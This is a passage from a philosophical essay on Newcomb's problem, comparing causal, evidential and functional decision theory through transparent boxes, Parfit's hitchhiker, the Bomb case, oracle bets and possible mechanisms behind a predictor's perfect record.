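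They also argue that anyone who expected to face transparent boxes would want to commit beforehand to one-boxing, and that she should therefore act as if she had. An evidential decision theorist would pay not to see the money, just as she would pay not to see the light in Wells's example. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a version in which this costs her $1. They don't think this is a very serious problem for her theory, since paying the dollar stops her from later making a choice she already considers worse.

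The predictor's record is also less impressive than it looks, because it can be checked only for people who saw a full box. In Arbital's version, all of them so far have taken only that box. People who saw an empty box never faced the situation that the prediction was about, and some of them indignantly insist that they would have left the $1,000. Arbital says they are probably wrong, because the predictor has been so accurate in the cases that can be checked. That would be good evidence if the two groups were similar, but a predictor who filled the box only for a few obvious one-boxers would have the same perfect record.

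A visible prediction can also reveal facts about things other than your choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota noticed that you could decide to take just one box if share prices rise by the end of the day, and both boxes otherwise. If the box is full and the predictor is right, prices will rise, so you can buy shares and make far more than a million. This works only if the predictor can foresee the stock market, because one who knows you very well but knows nothing about shares would lose her accuracy once your choice depended on their price.

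### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem from Derek Parfit, a driver finds you dying in the desert. She will take you to the city if you agree to pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when you arrive. She can't make you pay once you are there, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. If you reach the city, you know the driver believed you, just as you would know the prediction if you saw a full box.

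Someone who cares only about money and survival has nothing further to gain by paying, so causal and evidential decision theorists both keep the $1,000. If they know this about themselves in the desert, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there. Functional decision theorists pay. If the driver's 1% error rate applies to both kinds of people, their average losses are:

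People who would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

People who would not pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is equivalent to taking only one transparent box, since in both cases you give up $1,000 after learning that you have already received something worth a million. They find it odd that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest the reason may be that the most vivid detail is the money left behind in the box story and dying in the desert in the driver story, or that we feel it would be wrong to betray someone who saved our life.

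If the moral feeling explains the difference between the two cases, the difference isn't odd. A causal decision theorist who cares about keeping promises has an ordinary reason to pay the driver, but has made no promise to Newcomb's predictor. To compare the cases fairly, we have to imagine a hitchhiker who feels no gratitude and doesn't mind breaking a promise. It is much less obvious that this hitchhiker would be irrational to keep the money.

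The driver also only has to notice whether you are sincere in the desert, and doesn't have to predict anything directly. If you sincerely intended to pay but changed your mind in the city, she would still have been right that you were not lying. As in the toxin puzzle, you have to intend to do something that you will have no selfish reason to do later.

### The Bomb case

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case where ignoring what you know has much worse consequences. You have to take one of two open boxes. Taking the right box costs $100. The left box is free, but it contains a bomb if a predictor predicted that you would take the right one. If you take the box with the bomb, you will burn to death.

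The predictor, who died long ago, ran a simulation of you to see what you would do. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted you would go right and therefore put a bomb on the left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

Under causal and evidential decision theory, you should pay the $100. According to MacAskill, under functional decision theory you should take the bomb. If your procedure output "left", the simulation would also have gone left, the predictor would not have placed the bomb, and you would have saved $100. He thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that if you are certain what each option would give you, you should choose the one you value most.

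A defender of functional decision theory can answer by comparing policies before the predictor runs the simulation. People whose policy is to go right lose $100 every time. People whose policy is to go left, whatever the note says, lose nothing except in the one case in a trillion trillion when the predictor is wrong about them. Someone with this policy who finds the note has therefore been extremely unlucky. Their policy is still better on average unless they would need more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to compensate them for burning to death.

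This calculation assumes that the simulated person also read the note about the bomb. If the simulation ran without it, a better policy would be to go left unless a note warns you of a bomb. The simulation would go left, and the predictor would almost always leave out the bomb. If she predicted wrongly and left you the note, you would go right, pay $100 and live. FDT allows this policy because it treats "note" and "no note" as separate inputs. MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated person saw, but his objection would apply if he added that it was the same note.

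### Judging the act or the policy

Both sides can agree on all the figures in these examples and still disagree about whether to judge an act or a policy. We judge an act by asking what is best for someone given what she now knows, and a policy by asking how well it does across all the situations it covers, weighted by how probable they were before she learned which one she was in. The hitchhiker's policy of paying does well because it usually gets her out of the desert, although it costs her $1,000 when she is already safe.

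A policy can be the best one to have even if following it is not the best choice once the prediction is known. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can run a program that will publish a damaging secret unless her victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost her and the victim $1,000,000 each. She runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Refusing is the better policy, because she won't run the program against people she expects to refuse. But if the program is already running, paying $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000.

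MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear whether they are assessing acts, people or decision procedures. He compares this with a distinction in Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, according to which we should judge sets of rules by their consequences but judge acts by whether they follow the best rules. The right act may then have worse consequences than another. Functional decision theorists could similarly accept that leaving the $1,000 makes you poorer than taking it, and still call leaving it rational because it follows from the best policy.

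Yudkowsky and Soares probably wouldn't be satisfied with this, because they think a correct decision theory should recommend its own use. Causal decision theory doesn't, since someone who followed it would change how she made decisions if she expected to meet predictors in future. According to them, the philosopher James Joyce accepts this and thinks it can be rational to want to choose one way now and another way later.

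The essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes that we stop treating the dispute as one about decision theory and say instead that you sometimes have a reason to cooperate with your past self. It argues that this would be less counterintuitive. The description seems natural for the hitchhiker, who made a promise in the desert and benefited from it. It is less convincing in the Bomb case, because your past self made no promise and may never have heard of the predictor.

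Showing that a policy does better on average doesn't settle what someone should do once she knows which situation she is in. Causal decision theorists already agree that she should have adopted the policy beforehand if she could. To persuade them, a functional decision theorist needs to explain why someone should still give weight to situations she knows she is not in, which is hard to do in the Bomb case. But people who judge only acts, rather than policies, have to accept that accurate predictors will regularly leave them worse off, as in the hitchhiker case.

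### The oracle and the baseball bet

A speaker can also predict how your choice will turn out instead of what it will be. In Frank Arntzenius's baseball case, the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games, and you have to bet on one of the teams. The payoffs are:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| You bet on the Yankees | 1 | −2 |
| You bet on the Red Sox | −1 | 2 |

On average, betting on the Yankees gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, and betting on the Red Sox loses 0.7. But before you bet, an oracle who is never wrong tells you whether you will win. If she says you will win, the Yankees seem to offer a gain of 1 and the Red Sox a gain of 2. If she says you will lose, you seem to face a loss of 2 with the Yankees and 1 with the Red Sox. The Red Sox look better either way, so someone who reasons like this will always bet on them and lose 90% of the time.

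Leong, in *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*, thinks the mistake is to assume that what the oracle said would have been true whichever bet you made. Suppose the Yankees are going to win, and you would bet on them if you heard "you will win". The oracle can truthfully say this to you, even though you would have lost if you had bet on the Red Sox after hearing this, because her statement only has to be true of the bet you actually make.

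Sometimes the oracle can't truthfully tell you whether you will win your bet. Suppose again that the Yankees are going to win, but you would bet on the Red Sox if you heard "you will win" and on the Yankees if you heard "you will lose". Either announcement would be false, just as a prediction of what someone will do is false if they hear it and do the opposite.

Vladimir Nesov reworded Leong's principle to say that the prediction only has to be true in the world where the oracle delivers it. He imagined an oracle who charges a large fee after each prediction. You could avoid the fee by being someone to whom she can't deliver a true prediction. Nesov then noticed that his wording loses part of Leong's point. Even if the oracle has delivered her prediction, it doesn't have to be true of every choice you might make after hearing it.

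A prediction you hear can still be useful. If an oracle tells you that your taxi will arrive in one minute, you should get your coat, because the taxi will arrive whether or not you do. But if the oracle tells you that you will get your coat in time for the taxi, you can't treat that as fixed while deciding whether to get up, because its truth depends partly on what you do.

Leong believes that his principle also undermines the argument for two-boxing, which assumes that the prediction would have been the same if you had chosen differently. That conclusion seems too strong. If a true announcement need not have been true if you had chosen differently, the speaker might have said something else, or might have said the same words and been wrong. Causal decision theorists accept the second possibility, holding the speaker's words fixed but not their truth, so Leong's principle is consistent with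 their view.

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, considers an oracle who learns about the future from future events. Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal, but you don't know which is which. You have a decorative sticker to put on one of them. The oracle tells you that the gift you will put the sticker on contains the toy. Under evidential decision theory, you should put the sticker on your own gift, because that would be excellent evidence that the toy is yours.

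Gallow thinks the sticker can't help you, because Santa has already packed the gifts. To work out what would have happened if you had chosen differently, he imagines that you had chosen without any influence from the past. The toy would be in the same gift as before, and the sticker might be on the coal. He doesn't hold the oracle's words fixed, though he admits this is tempting because she spoke before you chose. If her words stayed true, the toy would have to be wherever you put the sticker. But in this story your choice influences what she says, and what she says may influence your choice. The choice is therefore part of its own causal past, so you can't hold that whole past fixed while changing the choice.

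So even if your choice caused what the speaker said, you might have no reason to choose as if you controlled what you care about. In the sticker case, you can influence the oracle's words but not who gets the toy. This is another way to accept step (3) of the counterfactual argument without getting useful advice from it.

### The blackmail letter

The difference between influencing a message and influencing what it is about also matters in a case that Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use against evidential decision theory. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether you would pay her $1,000 if she wrote to you. She sends you a letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

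- The house has termites.
- You will pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule and asks for the $1,000. Suppose that she is never wrong and that you have just received it.

An evidential decision theorist pays. Given the letter, the house has termites if and only if she refuses, so she expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. The tickle defence doesn't change her choice, because paying would still be good news even if she knew everything about her own beliefs and desires. Causal and functional decision theorists refuse, since paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

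To compare the policies, suppose that 1% of houses have termites:

| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | Gets the letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

The figures in the last column are 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 for people who would pay and 0.01 × $1,000,000 for people who would refuse. The formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus* would give $11,000 for those who would pay, because it includes the $1,000 payment even when no letter comes, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. Both groups have termites equally often, and their policies determine only which of them get letters.

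An evidential decision theorist could correctly point out that among people who receive a letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. But this compares the 99% of would-be payers whose houses are sound with the 1% of would-be refusers whose houses are infested, since only these people get the letter. If she chose a policy before any letter could arrive, she would also refuse, because paying loses $10,990 on average and refusing loses $10,000. So the trouble comes from applying her theory to the act after she has read the letter.

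Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the letter shows evidential decision theorists paying for good news that doesn't benefit them. They prefer an example without a predictor, in which a prisoner can pay $1 to tamper with a light that gives him evidence about whether his captors will torture him. Paying makes a bad signal less informative but doesn't change what will happen to him. However, the captors erase the prisoner's memory between rounds, which complicates the example because philosophers disagree about what he should then believe.

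Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse to pay the letter writer, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has termites and has received the letter. The causal decision theorist thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and would have lost $1,001,000. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the functional decision theorist thinks that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not sent the letter. This gives her no reason to pay, because her house would still have termites. In Newcomb's problem, whether the predictor puts money in a box depends on the choice it predicts, so a functional decision theorist who reasons the same way has a reason to take one box.

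## What can be inferred when the mechanism is unknown

Suppose you know nothing about how the speaker makes predictions. You know only that 100 people have faced the boxes, that half took one and half took both, and that the speaker predicted every choice correctly.

You can rule out luck, because someone guessing by coin toss would have about one chance in 10^30 of getting all 100 choices right. With a shorter record, it matters how you came to hear of the speaker. If a million people each guessed 20 choices at random, about one of them would get all 20 right, and you would be likely to hear about that person.

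You can also use the record to roughly estimate R, the speaker's reliability, but it doesn't show that R is 1. A speaker with an R of 0.97 would correctly predict 100 choices in a row nearly 5% of the time.

A record of predictions matching choices, however long, doesn't show why they match. The choices may have affected the predictions, the predictions may have affected the choices, or something earlier may have affected both.

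### Six ways to get an excellent record

At least six mechanisms could explain such a record:

- **A hidden switch.** An accomplice sees which boxes you take, then changes the written prediction and the contents of the closed box before you open it.
- **A signal from the future.** Your choice sends information back to the speaker.
- **Statistics.** The speaker knows how people of your age, education or nationality usually choose.
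- **A scan.** The speaker examines your brain or character and finds what will lead you to choose as you do.
- **A simulation.** The speaker runs a detailed model of you and sees what it chooses.
- **An announcement that sways you.** You hear the prediction and do what it says.

For each case, the table shows whether step (1) of the counterfactual argument ("had I chosen otherwise, the speaker would have said otherwise") is true and whether the choice causes the prediction.

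| Mechanism | Step (1) on the standard reading | Step (1) on the backtracking reading | Does the choice cause the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden switch | True | True | Yes, in the ordinary forward direction |
| Signal from the future | True | True | Yes, backwards in time |
| Statistics | False | True only if a different choice means you were a different kind of person | No |
| Scan | False | True if the scan found what led to your choice | No |
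| Simulation | False for the real person, true for the simulated one | True | Only the simulated person's choice does |
| Announcement | False | True if you do as predicted | No, the prediction causes the choice |

On the standard reading, step (1) is true only if the choice is a cause, so you need to know something about the mechanism before you can use step (1) to support step (3).

A hidden switch can change a note or the contents of a box, but it can't change words you have already heard. So in the opening case, your choice could affect the money without affecting what the speaker said.

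### Whether the problem leaves out the causal facts

*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) argues that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. Benford, a physicist, had worked with William Newcomb. Newcomb told him that he would take only the closed box because he saw no point in fighting "a God-like being".

Their argument starts from the probability of each combination of choice and prediction, which one can split up in two ways:

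P(choice and prediction) = P(choice) × P(prediction | choice)

P(choice and prediction) = P(prediction) × P(choice | prediction)

A player called Fearful uses the first equation. She thinks that she sets the probability of each choice and that the predictor sets how accurately the prediction matches her choice. If the predictor is perfect, she should take one box. A player called Realist uses the second equation. He thinks that the predictor sets the probability of each prediction, and that he can make his choice independent of the prediction because he doesn't know what it is, so he should take both boxes.

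Each game has one correct answer, but nobody can play both at once. Suppose 100 people play, half of them take one box, and the predictor is right 90% of the time:

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 45 | 5 |
| Took both boxes | 5 | 45 |

Of the 50 people the predictor expected to take one box, 45 did. Of the 50 she expected to take both, only 5 took one. So the choices are not independent of the predictions, contrary to Realist's assumption. Wolpert and Benford prove that this conflict arises whenever the predictor is right more than half the time about each choice, unless the player is certain to make one particular choice. They conclude that the degree of accuracy is irrelevant and that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed".

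Their analysis doesn't include time, so it would be the same if the "prediction" came after the choice and the predictor just watched what the player did. The figures alone show little about how the prediction was made, since a hidden switch that sometimes jams could produce the same table as a brain scan.

In causal terms, the objection is that the original problem lacks the information needed to solve it. One-boxing has the higher expected value if we add that the choice influences the prediction, and two-boxing does if we add that the two are causally independent. On this view, each complete version of Newcomb's problem has one rational answer, so the problem doesn't reveal a conflict within decision theory.

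Neal replies that Realist's game isn't Newcomb's problem. If the prediction and the choice were independent, the predictor would have no skill, and her skill is what makes the problem interesting. Two-boxers can accept her skill and every figure in the table, because the prediction can be statistically related to the choice without causally depending on it.

This seems right, because a causal decision theorist needs only causal independence, which the rules of Newcomb's problem stipulate. But someone who meets a real speaker can reasonably complain about missing information, since she sees the record but has no guarantee that the box will stay as it is.

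### A predictor who uses categories

Most of Neal's paper describes a version of Newcomb's predictor that could exist today, although many philosophers have treated the predictor as science fiction. The predictor sorts people into categories and relies on different groups tending to behave differently. For example, one category might contain people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are shorter than 180 cm and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Four yes-or-no questions like these create 16 categories.

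His simplest example has two groups. For every 1,000 people, the figures are:

| | People | Would take one box | Would take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Group B | 200 | 110 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |

The obvious method is to predict two-boxing for everyone in Group A and one-boxing for everyone in Group B. The predictor then correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4%). To be equally accurate for both, she can also predict one-boxing for a random 13.9% of Group A. She then correctly predicts roughly 116 one-boxers and 654 two-boxers, 77.0% of each.

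With an R of 0.77, one-boxing is worth $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000 under evidential decision theory (EDT). In another of his examples, with three groups, the highest possible R is 0.707. Both values of R are far above 0.5005, above which EDT favours one-boxing.

The predictor also needs to find out how people in each group choose. She can't just ask them, because with $1,000,000 at stake people may not do what they said they would. Neal imagines an unscrupulous predictor who stages fake rounds. She claims a certain accuracy, bribes people to say that she predicted their choices correctly, and watches what the players do. If their behaviour doesn't allow her to be as accurate as she claimed, she tries again with new players and a lower figure. Once the accuracy she claims matches the accuracy she can achieve, she can run honest rounds.

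An experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992 gives some support to the idea. They told 40 people that a computer program had studied their earlier answers and predicted their choice between two boxes. The program didn't exist, but 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high because the same 40 people were used to choose the rule and to test it. The stakes were also only about a dollar, so the experiment is weak evidence of what people would do for a million.

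### When the predictor's accuracy applies to you

The example of the speaker who used only nationality showed that a predictor can be right about 77% of people without being 77% likely to be right about you.

Neal thinks that Viger and colleagues overlook this in a story that makes fun of two-boxers. The predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She says yes, takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty. But she knows that nearly all philosophy graduate students take both boxes, so she could have worked out that it was empty before she chose, as if the box had been transparent.

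If you know less, the overall accuracy can be a reasonable guide. Suppose this accuracy, R, is 0.7 and there are two groups. You know which one you belong to, but nothing about how people in either group choose. If the groups are the same size, Neal calculates that you should think the predictor is 70% likely to be right about you. If they contain 60% and 40% of the population, the probability is 72.7% for someone in the larger group and 66.0% for someone in the smaller one.

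The difference can be much larger if you have some idea how the groups behave. In one example, R is still 0.7, but a member of a small group should think the predictor is 76.9% likely to be right if he takes one box and only 28.7% if he takes both. The million is then 76.9% likely if he takes one box and 71.3% if he takes both. EDT still recommends one box, because the gap of 5.6 percentage points is well over the 0.1 needed, but the advantage is much smaller than you would expect from the predictor's record.

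Private knowledge creates a similar difficulty. A philosophy student who used to be a military intelligence officer may doubt that figures for philosophy students apply to her. Someone who thinks of an unusual argument for two-boxing may doubt that the predictor expected it. Neal suggests that the predictor could reduce such doubts by not revealing the categories she uses.

### Why Neal takes both boxes

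Neal thinks you should take both boxes if the predictor uses categories. To make this easier to accept, he starts with the smoking lesion problem, where almost everyone agrees that smoking is reasonable. He then describes a version of Newcomb's problem without individual predictions.

Suppose you live in Toronto. You know that either 80% or 20% of Torontonians would take one box, but you don't know which. The predictor does know, and she makes the same prediction for everybody. If most people would take one box, she puts the million in every closed box, and otherwise she leaves them all empty.

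Before choosing, you think both possibilities are equally likely and consider yourself a typical Torontonian. If you take one box, the probability that most people would do the same becomes:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same calculation, if you take both boxes, you should be 80% confident that the closed one is empty. Under EDT, one-boxing is therefore worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. But everyone in Toronto finds the same thing in the closed box, so two-boxers there always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and one-boxers can't cite their winnings as an argument against two-boxing.

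An evidential decision theorist could instead compare winnings across many cities. If half the cities have 80% one-boxers and half have 20%, one-boxers will average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live in cities with full boxes. So the example doesn't remove the disagreement over whose winnings to compare, but it does make the two-boxer's comparison seem more natural, since switching from one box to two within Toronto would gain you $1,000 and change nothing else.

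Neal then returns to individual predictions, imagining a town settled by Norwegians and Italians where the predictor is right 80% of the time. She might use church membership, library records, bowling scores or what people order in restaurants. You don't know which she uses, or how any of them relates to your reasoning. But he thinks you would take both boxes if you knew the whole story, whatever it was, so you should also take both without knowing it.

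Arif Ahmed rejects this kind of argument. Your choice is evidence about what is in the box only until you learn the full story, so he thinks the situations before and after are different problems and can have different answers. This reply is consistent, but it means a one-boxer must be willing to act on a connection that she expects to ignore once she understands it. Many people will find this hard to accept when the connection depends on bowling scores.

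### A predictor who simulates you

A predictor is unlikely to achieve a nearly perfect record by sorting people into categories. For an R of about 0.9999, Neal thinks it would have to simulate people's thoughts in detail. A person's choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the problem "you-complete" because a predictor would need something close to a copy of you to solve it reliably.

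Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of you would be conscious, have the same thoughts as you, and believe it was standing in front of two boxes. So if you know the predictor uses such a simulation, you don't know whether you are the real person or the simulated one.

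As some functional decision theorists also argue, this changes the advice of causal decision theory (CDT). If you are real, taking one box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. If each possibility has a probability of 0.5 and you care about the real person's money, the expected gain from taking one box instead of both is:

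0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

The calculation doesn't include R, so CDT recommends one-boxing however accurate the predictor is.

A simulation that didn't care about the real person would have no reason to give up the $1,000. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, since the simulation is almost identical to the real person and can't be sure it isn't that person. This is plausible, but it further assumes something about what people want, and a strictly selfish player might not accept it.

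Neal argues against treating the real and simulated people as one person who has to make the same choice everywhere. In Neal's example, a predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, and every version of the person uses a random method that picks one box 5,999 times out of 6,000. The real person then takes the extra $1,000 once in 6,000 rounds, which is worth about 17 cents a round. At least two of the three simulations take both boxes only about once in 12 million rounds, which costs about 8 cents a round. The real person therefore averages about 8 cents a round more than someone who always takes one box, but only because the versions can choose differently.

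Neal concludes that CDT gives the right advice whether the predictor is nearly perfect or only fairly accurate. People feel drawn to one-boxing when the predictor is nearly perfect, and he thinks CDT supports that choice because only a simulation could be that accurate. When the predictor is less accurate, he thinks two-boxing is the sensible choice.

The weak point is the claim that only a conscious simulation could produce a nearly perfect record. That may be true of a predictor who has to predict everyone. But one who can choose whom to predict could pick people with firm opinions, such as philosophers who have defended one answer in print for years, and would hardly ever be wrong about them. There are also physical obstacles to simulating a person. Under quantum theory, nobody can exactly copy an unknown physical state without disturbing it, and we don't know whether a rougher copy would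 be enough. If a simulation is possible but isn't conscious, Neal would treat it like prediction from categories and take both boxes.

### Tests that separate the mechanisms

We can't tell from a record which mechanism produced it, so we would need to change the conditions and see whether the speaker is still right. Three tests are particularly useful.

The first is to let a random device make the choice after the prediction. The device should give each option an even chance, and the chooser should always do what it indicates. The second is to seal the prediction and the closed box beforehand, with independent witnesses, so that nobody can change them. The third is to hide the prediction from the chooser. The expected results are:

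| Mechanism | Late random device | Sealed prediction and box | Prediction hidden from the chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden switch | Still right | No better than ordinary guessing | Still right |
| Signal from the future | Still right | Still right | Still right |
| Statistics | Right half the time | No change | No change |
| Scan | Right half the time | No change | No change |
| Simulation | Right half the time, unless it covers the device | No change | No change |
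| Announcement | Right half the time | No change | No better than ordinary guessing |

The random device works like an intervention in a causal graph because it stops the chooser's character from affecting the choice, but it needs to give even odds. Neal describes players who choose randomly, half of them with an 80% chance of taking one box and half with a 20% chance. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart will be right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers, even though she can't predict what any device will do.

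It also matters who supplies the device, because one supplied by the speaker may have a fixed result. And "random" has to mean more than hard to guess. Someone could decide to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. The result might surprise her, but a predictor who simulated her thoughts could work it out. Robert Nozick's original rules would interfere with this test, because his predictor leaves the box empty if it foresees that the player will choose randomly.

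Each version of the story automatically passes a different test. In the opening case, nobody can change the prediction after you hear it, but hearing it may have influenced your choice. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is secret, so it can't influence your choice, but you have to trust that nobody will change the contents of the box.

None of these tests distinguishes between statistics, a scan and a simulation. One way to do so is to limit the information the speaker is given. If the speaker does just as well with only a form giving people's age and education, statistics are probably enough. Another is to ask the speaker to predict everything the chooser will write down while thinking. A full simulation could provide that, but a scan that had only found a leaning towards one-boxing could not.

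If a speaker passed all three tests, the only mechanisms left of the six would be a signal from the future and a simulation that also covered the device. It would still be sensible to look for a fault in the tests first, because a bribed witness is a much more ordinary explanation than backward causation.

### Leslie's 20,000 rounds

In the philosopher John Leslie's version of Newcomb's problem, from *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), the record of predictions seems to pass the test of random choice. The player has faced the boxes 20,000 times, always deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. Whenever he opened the closed box, he found a message from a "Professor Laplace" that correctly stated his choice and said that the professor had predicted it.

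Leslie rejects backward causation as too strange. He suggests instead that the universe is deterministic and that the professor has an extremely accurate computer model of the player and his surroundings. The model runs faster than the player does, so when the player takes both boxes, his replica has already done the same. Leslie says that the player "quasi-causes" the replica's choice, meaning that he can make sure of it without causing it.

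Leslie explains the idea with a universe whose two halves are mirror images. If you throw a stone at a bird, your double in the other half does too. You don't cause the other bird's death, but you can guarantee it by throwing yours. He thinks this is as good as causation for getting things done, so he takes one box. His position is close to the view that the dependence is logical, but he relies on similarities between people and their replicas rather than on a shared computation.

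But the 20,000 rounds don't show that the professor has a replica. The player says he chose "as randomly as I could", but people who try to be unpredictable usually produce patterns. Even if his choices looked random to him, they would still come from his brain, and a good enough model of it could predict them. He would have learned more from 20 rounds of choosing with an independent random device.

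The player also reads each message only after he has chosen, so the story allows for a hidden switch that delivers the right message and amount of money at the last moment. Leslie himself lists reasons to doubt that anyone could build the replica. Examining the brain in enough detail might destroy it, quantum physics limits what anyone can measure, and tiny errors can grow quickly. Given these difficulties, a trick box seems the better explanation of a perfect record.

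Leslie would still take one box if the predictions were right only 60% of the time. He argues that it makes no difference whether a computer is wrong in 8% of cases because its electricity supply is unreliable or because its model of you is crude. But he doesn't think every correlation is enough. If a gene causes both smoking and a disease, your decision to smoke doesn't quasi-cause your identical twin to develop the disease, because the decision can match only the twin's behaviour, not their shared genes. So he too needs to know something about the mechanism. If the professor had only tested the player for a gene, there would be no replica whose behaviour the player could guarantee.

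### Choosing without knowing the mechanism

A causal decision theorist who doesn't know the mechanism can divide her confidence among the possibilities. Let *q* be her credence that the choice fixes what is in the closed box, through a hidden switch or a signal from the future. If the link is perfect, Lewis's formula favours taking only the closed box when *q* is greater than 0.001, as in the earlier example.

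Now suppose the link works only 90% of the time. One-boxing is then worth $799,000 more than two-boxing if the link exists and $1,000 less if it doesn't. She should take one box if:

*q* × $799,000 > (1 − *q*) × $1,000

*q* > 0.00125

So making the link less reliable hardly changes the threshold. Even at 60% reliability, it is only 0.005.

The same method works for a simulation. Let *s* be her credence that she is a simulation that cares about the real player's money. She should take one box if:

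*s* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *s*) × $1,000

*s* > 1/1,001, or about 0.000999

The two doubts can also add up. A credence of 0.0005 in a perfect link and one of 0.0006 in being such a simulation would each alone be too low to favor one-boxing, but together they make one-boxing slightly better.

These thresholds are low because the closed box may hold 1,000 times as much as the open one. If the larger prize were $10,000 instead of $1,000,000, *q* would have to exceed 0.1, and suspicion of a trick would lead few people to take only the closed box.

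Some suspicions don't favour one-boxing. If you suspect that there is no million at all, you may as well take the $1,000. You might also imagine a spiteful switch that empties the box when you take it alone and fills it when you take both. Without a record, you might give this the same credence as a helpful switch, and the two possibilities would cancel out. The speaker's record rules out equal credence, because one-boxers would have found nothing if the switch were spiteful.

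A long perfect record can also increase *q*. As an invented example, suppose you start with a credence of 0.0001 in a switch that never fails, and the rest of your credence is that the speaker is a judge of character who is right 90% of the time. After 20 correct predictions in a row, your credence in the switch should be about 0.0008, which is too low to favour one-boxing. After 50, it should be about 0.019, which is far more than enough. A long perfect record can therefore give a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box, but only because it should make her more suspicious that someone is changing the contents. The effect would be much weaker if she also took seriously the possibility of a brain scan that is right 99.9% of the time, since such a scan would explain the record almost as well.

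### Whether anyone could be certain

A two-boxer will reply that none of this applies to Newcomb's problem, which stipulates that *q* is 0. Neal's rules exclude any such influence, and his players have such good evidence of this that they ignore the chance that they are wrong. Under these rules, CDT recommends taking both boxes unless you might be a simulation.

This is a fair reply to someone who uses the sums to argue that CDT recommends one-boxing in the standard problem. A thought experiment can stipulate what its characters know, just as a probability problem can stipulate a fair coin even if no real coin is perfectly fair.

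Readers may not be able to share the certainty they are asked to imagine. If someone described a stranger who had never been wrong in 20,000 rounds, most of us would suspect a trick, and giving that suspicion a probability of one in 1,000 would justify taking one box. Some people drawn to one-boxing may be responding to this doubt without noticing it, in which case their intuition isn't evidence against CDT.

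A player can take both boxes without complete certainty if *q* and *s* are low enough, and people are often more than 99.9% sure of things. She could reasonably be that sure that her choice won't send a signal into the past, but she would probably need to inspect the box to be equally sure that it contained no hidden switch. Nozick suggested imagining a friend who can see into the back of the closed box and would want you to take both boxes whatever she saw. But if the friend thought that someone might empty the box as soon as you reached for the $1,000, she couldn't give that advice just from knowing what the box contained now.
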